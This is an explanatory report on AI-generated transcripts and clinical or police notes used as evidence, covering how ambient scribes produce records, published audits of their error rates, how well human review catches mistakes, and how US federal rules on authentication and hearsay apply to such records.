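# Machine-generated records as evidence: AI transcripts, notes and summaries in courts and clinics

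## What is a machine-generated record, and how is one made?

A machine-generated record is a transcript, note, report or summary that software wrote, wholly or in part. The software works from a source, usually a recording of people talking, such as a patient and her doctor or a driver and the officer who stopped him. The result goes into the same files as records that people wrote, and others rely on it in the same way. For example, a second doctor may prescribe from the note, and years later a lawyer may offer it at trial to prove what the patient said.

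In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis trace how the name for medical speech-to-text software changed over a decade, from transcription software to digital scribe to ambient AI scribe. They also borrow a three-stage scheme for how records are made. In the first stage, people write the record themselves, with help from dictation and templates. In the second, software turns a conversation into a summary and a person oversees it. In the third, software would write the record alone and call on a person only for exceptions. Writing in August 2025, they judged that medicine had moved firmly into the second stage within about three years. An ambient scribe, which records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for a person to sign, belongs to that stage.

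These tools have spread quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 73% of US hospitals used AI for ambient documentation in 2025, the most common of the 16 uses in the survey. The survey counts a hospital as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the software, so figures for individual doctors are much lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, put the share using voice tools such as ambient scribes at 29%. Use was lower in British general practice. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 general practitioners from August 2025, found that 14% used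 a scribe and another 39% meant to start soon. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports that police departments from San Francisco to Georgia were by then piloting software that writes reports from body-camera audio.

### From speech to signed record

The process starts with an audio recording. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe how it works in their cardiology department at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. The doctor asks the patient for consent and taps a smartphone, which serves only as a microphone. At the end of the visit, the phone uploads an audio file. That file may already differ from the sound in the room. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask whether a product reduces background noise, boosts weak signals, filters out frequencies, or cuts interruptions and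 long silences. This clean-up is harmless enough for a clinical note, but in a dispute about how a person answered a question, one side might want to hear the long silence before the answer.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript by finding the most probable words for the sounds. Its mistakes can be very different from a human typist's. Meijer and de Jong saw *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, transcribed as a remark that the patient was having no fun.

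The software also separates the voices and assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker, a step called diarization. This matters because "I stopped taking it" means something different if the patient's husband said it. NHS England's guidance includes the question of whether users can move speech from the wrong speaker to the right one, and UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation*, a university compliance page, lists misattributed statements among the common risks.

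According to FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* (December 2025), an AI-written police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because his body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* in the background. Accounts of the incident differ. In The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the city's police chief tells much the same story about another department, West Jordan, with a Harry Potter film on the television. In both versions, the recording was accurate, but the software treated a film's dialogue as events at the scene.

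Next, a large language model, software that generates text, writes the draft. At OLVG this takes 15 to 60 seconds. UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, tells patients that the draft is a concise summary, not a word-for-word record of the conversation. NHS England distinguishes extractive summaries, which take their content directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. An abstractive draft may contain no sentence that anyone said.

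A draft may also draw on sources other than the conversation. The OLVG software can read the patient's chart, so when a patient mentions a "diuretic", the draft can name the furosemide, 20 mg once daily, on her prescription list. Meijer and de Jong count this as a major advantage, and it surely is one for a cardiologist dealing with long medication lists. But a reader of the note may be unable to tell which lines came from the patient that morning and which came from a chart entry made a year earlier. Drafts can also contain errors. One of Meijer and de Jong's drafts included advice to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer treatment to a heart specialist.

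A person then edits the draft. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) observed clinicians in the English Midlands doing this. Some edited inside the patient's electronic record. Others used a separate phone app and copied the text into the record by hand, which adds a risk of pasting the wrong passage or leaving one out. In police work, Axon's Draft One inserts prompts throughout the draft that the officer must fill in or delete before continuing.

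An editor may check a draft against the recording or against memory. Cresswell and colleagues put their own research interviews through AI transcription and then corrected each transcript against the original audio. The clinicians in their study reviewed the note when the visit ended, which in practice means checking it against memory. In Draft One's standard closing statement, the officer vouches for the report as "an accurate representation of my recollection". Whether review from memory catches errors is an empirical question, but a reviewer who misremembers or skims has nothing in front of her that would reveal the mistake.

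Edits can be traced only if the system keeps the draft as well as the final text. The Park Record reported that Axon's Draft One does not keep the draft, though Axon advertises an unalterable audit log of who used the tool, when, and on what evidence. Such a log could show a defence lawyer that an officer used the software on a given night, but not what the officer changed.

In the last step, sign-off, a named person reviews the draft and adopts it as their own record. According to UTHealth Houston's page, the clinician who signs assumes responsibility for the contents. At OLVG, which deletes its audio after a week, the signed note may soon be the only full account left.

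### An invented example

In an invented case, meant to be ordinary, a woman who has been prescribed a blood thinner, a drug that lowers the risk of clots and strokes, sees her doctor for 12 minutes while an ambient scribe records the visit. At a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the transcript is about 1,800 words long. The note is 350 words, about one for every five spoken. The patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking the blood thinner two weeks ago, but the signed note lists her as still taking it.

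The error could have come in at several points, but if the recording and the transcript are both right, it most likely came from the chart. Her medication list still shows the drug as current, and the language model, given one spoken sentence that conflicted with a formal prescription, wrote a line that agrees with the prescription. The line looks normal, and the doctor, reading quickly between patients, misses it. UTHealth Houston illustrates inappropriate use with a similar scenario, in which a provider signs several AI-drafted notes without reading them and some wrongly document that patients were taking their medicines.

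| What the visit leaves behind | What it contains about the blood thinner |
|---|---|
| Audio file, 12 minutes | Her voice: she stopped two weeks ago |
| Transcript, about 1,800 words | The same sentence, under her name |
| Draft note | The drug, as a current medicine |
| Edit history, if the system keeps one | No change to that line |
| Signed note, 350 words | The drug, as a current medicine |
| Audit log | Times of recording, drafting and signing; nothing about the drug |

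Only the first two items contain the truth, and a clinic is least likely to treat those two as part of the medical record. UCSF Health, for instance, calls the recording a temporary aid and does not give patients a copy.

### Device logs, transcripts and summaries

Machine-generated records differ in how much the software decides. The software decides least in a device log. A blood pressure machine or satellite tracker measures something and stores the value in a format its designers chose in advance. The reading may be wrong, but an engineer can find out by testing the device against a known pressure or location.

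A transcript involves more because the software has to choose words, and the "plant care" example shows how wrong those choices can be. The software does not choose which words matter, however. Anyone with the recording can check the transcript line by line, and two careful listeners will mostly agree on the result.

Software that writes a summary also chooses what to leave out and how to phrase the rest. Draft One and its competitor Code Four both let the user set the level of detail, from a basic synopsis to a play-by-play, so one recording can yield quite different reports without any factual errors. A 12-minute conversation has no single correct 350-word version to compare the note with. A checker can establish that the blood thinner line is false, but must use judgment to decide whether the note should have mentioned the patient's worry about side effects.

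NHS England considers a product that only produces transcripts, which a qualified user can easily verify, to be probably not a medical device, but one that also summarises with generative AI probably is. In the United States, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence published a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence in August 2025. The text, in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, exempted "simple scientific instruments", and according to the accompanying note, the concern arises where a machine "draws inferences and makes predictions". The committee dropped the exemption when it rewrote the rule in May 2026, and the rule now defines artificial intelligence by the capacity to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Transcripts are hard to classify under either wording, because speech recognition is technically prediction, but a lawyer reading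 a transcript would be unlikely to call it an inference.

### Authentication and reliability

The authentication of a machine-generated record is easy to confuse with its reliability. Authenticating a record means showing that it is what the party offering it, the proponent, claims it is. A record is reliable if its contents are likely to be correct.

Suppose the woman in the example has a stroke a month later and sues the clinic, and the clinic offers the signed note to prove that she was taking her blood thinner. The clinic is the proponent and she is the opponent. In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), Rule 901 requires the proponent to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims. A member of the records staff can testify that this is the note in her chart, with the right date and the doctor's signature.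 The clinic can also produce a hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, to show that the note is identical to the one the doctor signed. This evidence is accurate and the note satisfies the rule, but the note is still wrong about whether she was taking the drug, which is the question that decides the lawsuit. Better technical proof of authenticity would not help her, because a hash can show only that the false line has been there since the doctor signed the note.

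The note passes the test because the clinic claims only that it is the document the doctor signed. The committee that wrote the rule warns in its notes that meeting the test "by no means assures admission", since other bars may remain, such as the rule against hearsay, a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", which is a matter of reliability. The committee's notes cite X-rays as the familiar example and computers as a more recent one. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, conceded in October 2025 that the provision conflates authenticity with reliability. He still advised against repealing it, because proponents might need it for evidence from electric scales and blood pressure machines.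 *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, tests that concern by reviewing federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. It finds nineteen that discuss authentication under the provision, almost all about phones, computers and similar devices, and only two in which the proponent had relied on it.

The confusion has practical effects. The essay cites a federal appeals court's view that a party offering Google Earth images would have to establish that the program is reliable and accurate, which is much harder than showing that the images came from Google Earth. Even that proof could miss an error in an ambient scribe's note. A clinic might prove that its software gets medication lists right in the great majority of visits, but the note would still be wrong about this patient, who had stopped her blood thinner two weeks before.

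## How often are AI transcripts and notes wrong, and does human review catch the errors?

Published studies have found errors in anywhere from about one in twenty AI-drafted notes to nearly all of them. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error and whether they had a transcript to check the notes against.

### Errors in clinical notes

In the most detailed audit so far, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Fifty-seven were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. An AI model searched each note for errors and proposed 5,898 that looked important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one against the transcript, and a third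 broke ties. After this check, 618 of the proposed errors remained, in 177 notes (31.3% of the total).

Two clinicians, one of them a co-author of the study, checked samples without knowing which candidate errors had been rejected. The co-author upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and the outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also accepted all 13 rejected candidates mixed into their samples. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to agree with a flag when shown one.

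Medication and allergy errors formed the largest group. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products documented physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Another note listed a heart tracing as done that day when the clinic still had to arrange it. Errors like these are especially bad in a lawsuit because they record a plan or a patient's account as something the doctor did or saw.

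AI summaries can also give a false reason for a change in treatment. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes one that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. The record showed that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one.

The scribes in the audit by Fox and colleagues had no access to a patient chart, so some made up names and dates that a chart would have supplied. The error rate falls to 24.8% if those two kinds of error are excluded. But without charts, the audit could not have found the error in the blood thinner example, where the chart contradicted a correct statement in the conversation.

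The error count also depends on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues told the reviewing models to reject any finding with a defensible excuse, the models upheld 9.3% of a sample of candidate errors. With a lenient instruction, the same model upheld 79.0% on the same evidence. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contain an error. The strict figure is more useful for disputed records because it counts only errors for which the reviewing models found no defensible excuse.

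Audits of real visits usually have to rely on the doctor to find errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. The doctors found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and content from the visit that the software had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. The doctors judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so the study would miss any error that matched a doctor's faulty recollection.

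Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47%. If these errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would still have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰). Errors probably cluster in difficult visits, so the share of affected notes would be somewhat smaller.

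Most audits find that omissions are the most common error. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial products on scripted visits and found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up only 23.1% of errors. However, the share of notes with an omission was similar in that audit (15.4%) and at UC Davis (18%).

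A government test in Canada drew the most public attention. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribe products for doctors to buy. Each vendor had turned two simulated consultations into notes, and 12 of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), nine invented information and 17 missed key details. The vendors made the notes unsupervised, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

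Critics replied that the test was out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk said that the products dated from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. His point about the products' age is fair, but the audit by Fox and colleagues used products from the summer of 2026 and found the same kinds of error. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported similar findings that August from Healthwatch England, which represents patients. Falk's point about review depends on how well clinicians check the notes.

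### Do doctors write better notes?

Doctors' own notes are a poor benchmark. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with their transcripts. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The study used a looser standard than the team's audit of scribes, and many of the discrepancies were missing facts that a concise note could reasonably omit, so the figures do not establish that doctors do worse than software.

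Direct comparisons of AI and human notes disagree. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* scored 18 pairs of notes for the same appointments, and the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which thirty raters, without knowing who had written each note, scored notes from eleven scribe products below notes by human note-takers on every measure. For use as evidence, the accuracy score matters most, and a false line may be more persuasive in a well-organised note than in a messy one.

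### Word error rate

Researchers grade transcripts by word error rate. They line the transcript up with a correct version, count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the correct version (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor says, "She is not taking the blood thinner", which is seven words.

| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate | Meaning |
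|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is taking the blood thinner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/7 = 14% | Reversed |
| She isn't taking a blood thinner | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 = 43% | Kept |

The formula gives every word the same weight, so the dangerous transcript gets the better score. In the invented example, dropping a "not" from the 1,800-word transcript of the whole visit would add only 0.06 percentage points to the rate.

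Word error rate is still useful for comparing recording conditions. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, lists rates of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health settings and 71% for emergency department notes. These rates come from different systems and years, so the setting alone does not explain the differences. Word error rate cannot be used to grade a summary, because a summary has no single correct wording.

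### Accents, speech disorders and police audio

Average error rates may hide much higher rates for some groups, and there is little evidence on this for ambient scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* warns that faulty transcription may make notes less accurate, particularly for underrepresented speakers. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results. The auditor pointed out that software may misinterpret health details when a patient or doctor has an unfamiliar accent.

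*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, apparently in part because they paused for longer. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a later study of an orthopaedic office, six of 68 AI notes had critical inaccuracies. Five had background words or fragments of conversation in key parts of the note, and the sixth repeated a three-word phrase that nobody had said.

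Interpreters are another source of error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, medical students acted out five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Of these mistakes, 55% appeared in one AI scribe's notes and 60% in the other's. A record of such a visit can match the English on the recording and still misstate what the patient said in Spanish.

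None of these audits used police or courtroom recordings, so we can't use them to estimate error rates for arrest reports or hearing transcripts. Emergency departments are probably the closest medical equivalent, because they are noisy and several people talk at once. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a systematic review that found error rates above 50% in conversations and recordings with several speakers. A roadside stop may well be harder to transcribe than a clinic visit, because there is traffic, the microphone is on a moving officer, and the people talking have reason to interrupt each other.

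### How much reviewers change

Earlier research on dictated clinical notes supports human review. In 2018 Li Zhou and colleagues studied notes that doctors had dictated to speech recognition software. The raw text had errors in 7.4% of words. The rate fell to 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and to 0.3% after the doctor signed it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other fields, reports that human review of speech recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

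In the 2018 study, transcriptionists corrected nearly all of the errors before the doctor looked at the text, leaving only a few for the doctor to catch. Ambient scribes have removed the transcriptionist, so the doctor now has to catch all of the errors.

Clinicians usually make few changes to AI-drafted notes. At UC Davis, doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual doctors' average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *KnowBench* (2026) reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of what a system in everyday use had drafted, but notes that keeping text does not show that it is correct. Some of the retained text may have been template wording or material carried forward from earlier visits, which clinicians do not always read.

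A low editing rate can mean that drafts are accurate or that reviewers are careless. British survey data suggest that both happen. Among the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

### How many errors reviewers miss

Planting errors gives a cleaner test of human review, because the researcher knows what the reviewer should have found. In the best-known experiment, which used replies to patients' online messages rather than notes, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, though the exact fraction is uncertain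 with only four such drafts. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. Doctors may also catch more errors in notes on visits they attended than in replies to strangers.

Fox and colleagues report that doctors in the experiment with planted errors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. Omissions could still plausibly escape review more often. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a reader can see a false statement and delete it, but has to notice an omission and then reconstruct the missing statement from memory. This argument may hold better for long notes than for short messages, but nobody seems to have tested that.

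*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined real behaviour, using software to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded, so clinicians do filter out bad text. Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts. Failures to escalate a patient's care, for example, were 1.1 percentage points more common, but in 132 drafts that difference amounts to one or two messages and could easily be chance.

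Reviewers may also trust software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured this in diagnosis. When the AI's advice was wrong, clinicians who saw it were right 53% of the time, compared with 63% for clinicians working alone. Reviewing a draft note differs from making a diagnosis because the clinician heard the conversation, but a fluent draft may also shape what she remembers of it.

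Software checkers also tend to miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues gave AI models pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error, and measured how often the model scored the flawed note lower, where chance would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions. Performance improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

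Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no study had measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in AI-drafted notes or whether the notes they sign are accurate. They added that review can protect a record only if the reviewer is competent and the review actually happens, and that published evidence on ambient scribes covers neither condition.

### From error rate to surviving errors

A rough estimate is still possible. If a share *e* of drafts contains an error and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, the number of signed notes per 1,000 that are still wrong is:

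Surviving errors = 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*)

At the UC Davis rate of 5.3% for potentially serious errors, 53 of every 1,000 drafts need correcting. If doctors catch one third of these, as they did with the planted errors, about 35 drafts remain uncorrected (53 × 2/3). The table adds the audit's broader rate and a more optimistic catch rate of 88%, the reduction *For the record* reports for speech recognition notes (from 63.6% to 7.8%).

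| Drafts with an error, per 1,000 | Still wrong if reviewers catch 33% | Still wrong if reviewers catch 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 53 (potentially serious, Taylor and colleagues) | 35 | 7 |
| 313 (any verified failure, Fox and colleagues) | 209 | 38 |

A clinic without transcriptionists is probably closer to the first column of results, though that catch rate comes from 20 doctors answering messages. The 53 may also be too low, because it counts only errors that doctors noticed when asked to look. At 35 per 1,000, more than 260 of the 7,545 notes from the two-month UC Davis pilot would contain a potentially serious error after sign-off.

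### After the recording is gone

All of these figures depend on someone having kept a record to compare the note with. Fox and colleagues could count omissions because they had a transcript of every consultation, which was possible because no real patients were involved. Once a hospital like OLVG has deleted its audio, a later auditor can compare the signed note only with the chart and the doctor's memory. The auditor cannot tell whether the patient mentioned a symptom that the note leaves out, or whether the patient's husband said the words attributed to the patient. Nor can the auditor calculate error rates by accent for the clinic's own patients, or tell whether a mistake came from the speech recognition, the language model or the doctor's edits.

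When software does not keep its draft, as with Draft One, outside researchers cannot measure how many errors officers correct. Even when a vendor tracks edits, the data may be incomplete. At UC Davis, technical problems left note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* states that no established standards exist for audit trails of how software generates a clinical note.

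Harm to patients is even harder to trace. Leung and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody systematically collects data on clinical errors or bad outcomes attributable to scribes. Some researchers want clinics to keep transcripts so that this data can be collected. Without a transcript, the false line in the invented example would pass an audit, because the signed note and the medication list both show the woman taking her blood thinner.

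## What must be shown before a US court admits a machine-generated record?

In a US federal court, the party offering a machine-generated record must show that it is genuine and that the hearsay rule does not exclude it. In a criminal case, the accused may also have a constitutional right to question whoever made the record. None of these rules requires proof that the record is correct, so a federal judge would probably admit the signed note in the blood thinner example even though it contains a false line.

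### Authenticating the note and the transcript

Rule 901(a) sets a low bar. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. The committee's original notes, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), treat authentication as "a special aspect of relevancy". A note from another patient's chart, for example, would prove nothing about the patient at issue.

In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, applied the rule to text messages on a pink phone seized from a man's cell. Data extracted from the phone listed its owner as "Adrian", the man's first name. He argued his cellmate could have sent the messages. The court held that the government needed only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for a jury to find in its favour, and that the jury would decide who had sent the messages.

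The clinic can meet this requirement through a member of its records staff. The woman can meet it for the transcript, if it still exists, by testifying that she was at the visit and that the text matches what she and the doctor said. Rule 901(b)(1) allows this kind of proof from any witness with knowledge, including for recordings. In a ruling covered by eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic* (2026), Judge Colombell accepted a recording from June 2024 based on two sworn declarations and rejected the other side's objections about chain of custody and the lateness of the proof.

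Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence about a "process or system", could help if nobody remembers the conversation. It requires showing that the system gives accurate results, which is manageable for a satellite tracker. For an ambient scribe, given the error rates in published audits, the parties would argue about what "accurate" means. A clinic could avoid that argument by calling a witness, since the methods in Rule 901(b) are only examples.

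Most proponents seem to avoid Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, examines 19 federal opinions, 12 civil and seven criminal. Only two proponents had relied on the rule. In eight cases the opponent raised it, often to argue that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen of the opinions mention testimony from a witness with knowledge, which suggests that proponents have an easy substitute. The essay counts only written opinions, so it would miss routine uses that nobody disputed. Only one of the 19 cases involved AI.

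### Certificates in place of a live witness

A proponent can also authenticate a record with a signed certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(11) allows this for business records. According to Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, two more provisions took effect in December 2017. Rule 902(13) covers the output of an electronic system, such as website contents or a security system's entry records, and Rule 902(14) covers digital copies of data from a device. Under the rule text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

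| Certificate | Who might sign it in the example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 902(11), business record | The clinic's records manager | Someone with knowledge supplied the note's contents near the time of the visit, and the clinic routinely makes and keeps such notes | Whether the blood thinner line is true |
| 902(13), output of a system | An engineer who knows the scribe | The transcript came from the scribe, which produces accurate results | Whether it was accurate at this visit |
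| 902(14), copied data | A technician who compared hashes | The copy of the audio file matches the original | Who is speaking, and whether anyone altered the file before the copying |

The 902(13) certificate covers a record's authenticity, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules of evidence. The certificate's wording includes accuracy, but the committee says it "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The opponent can still raise hearsay and, in a criminal case, the right to confront witnesses.

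A certificate with too little detail about a record's origins or reliability can fail even to establish authenticity. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), the only AI case in the *Texas Law Review* essay, the government offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform. Someone had allegedly decrypted and organised the messages with AI. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets across the board because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. In a 2023 case, a Mississippi federal court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. Capra, the committee's reporter, later noted that the *Gogic* court had arguably erred by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

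An engineer asked to certify an ambient scribe could probably vouch for its speech recognition, at least for a clear recording of two people in a quiet room. She would probably find it much harder to swear to the accuracy of its summaries, because they have no single correct wording.

### The two standards of proof in Rule 104

Rule 104 divides questions about evidence between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the proponent must show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard for facts on which an item's relevance depends. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find such a fact. The lower standard applies to authentication and the higher one to the conditions of the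 hearsay exceptions.

A judge who thinks there is only a 40% chance that a transcript comes from the patient's visit can still admit it, because a reasonable jury might disagree. But if she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the clinic made the note near the time of the visit, the note fails a condition of the business records exception, and she must exclude it unless another exception applies. In deciding whether the note meets that condition, she can consider material that the jury could never see, including studies of how often AI scribes make mistakes.

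The Advisory Committee said courts have sometimes confused the two standards, so it proposed rewriting the rule. The Judicial Conference published the proposal in its *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) on August 14, 2026, and comments are due by February 15, 2027. The change could take effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest.

The draft adds a sentence to Rule 104(a) that explicitly states the higher standard. It also drops conditional relevance from Rule 104(b). The current rule treats some evidence as relevant only if another fact is true. For example, the woman's remark that she had stopped her blood thinner can show what the doctor knew only if he heard it. The committee argues that the category is unnecessary because nearly all evidence depends on some other fact. Under the new text, the proponent of any evidence would have to show that a jury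 could reasonably find it relevant, and the judge could rely on common knowledge as well as proof. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, expects the concept to disappear soon.

For machine-generated records, the change would be small. The draft's committee note lists Rule 901 among the rules that keep the lower standard, so authentication would stay easy. The new sentence in Rule 104(a) might help opponents a little by making it harder to argue that doubts about a hearsay exception are for the jury to weigh. The committee is holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) that would apply the higher standard to items the opponent has shown may be AI fakes.

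### Should Rule 901(b)(9) go?

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9), the "process or system" provision. He calls it "an apple among oranges" because every other example in Rule 901(b) is a way to authenticate a particular item, such as a letter or a voice on a recording, while this one describes a system that can generate any number of items. He also objects that the lower standard of proof applies because the provision is among the authentication rules. A judge who doubts that an AI tool works would have to let the jury decide as long as reasonable jurors could disagree. If an expert witness relied on the same tool, the judge herself would have to be persuaded that it works.

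Capra advised against repeal partly because he was worried about scales and blood pressure machines. He also called repeal "a major step" and said the committee would first have to consider its consequences. The committee agreed with him in November 2025, though it described the provision as "an odd fit".

The *Texas Law Review* essay has evidence for and against repealing Rule 901(b)(9). In ten of the 17 cases where the proponent had not relied on the provision, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible, so repeal might disrupt very little. But the provision is sometimes the only check on reliability when an ordinary witness presents computer data. Draft Rule 707, which would apply the test for expert evidence to some AI output, no longer covers computer data produced without AI. The essay therefore recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now. That seems right,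 especially since the draft may never become law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Imwinkelried has the better argument about where a reliability test belongs, but repeal alone would leave some computer evidence without one.

### Hearsay and the software's words

Once the note is shown to be authentic, the hearsay rule applies. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. A signed note can combine the words of a patient, a program and a doctor, and Rule 805 requires a separate justification for each layer that is hearsay.

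Courts have generally held that a machine's own output is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. The best-known example is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), in which a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The government offered a Google Earth satellite image with a marker at the place of arrest, labelled with its coordinates. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed and labelled it automatically after someone typed in the coordinates. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court treated concerns about machine error as a matter for the authentication rules.

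In *Malia LLC v. State Farm* (2025), the court extended this approach to an insurer's wind report, which combined storm models, radar data and AI to estimate what had happened at a property. According to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court rejected a hearsay objection, citing a consensus among the appeals courts that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay.

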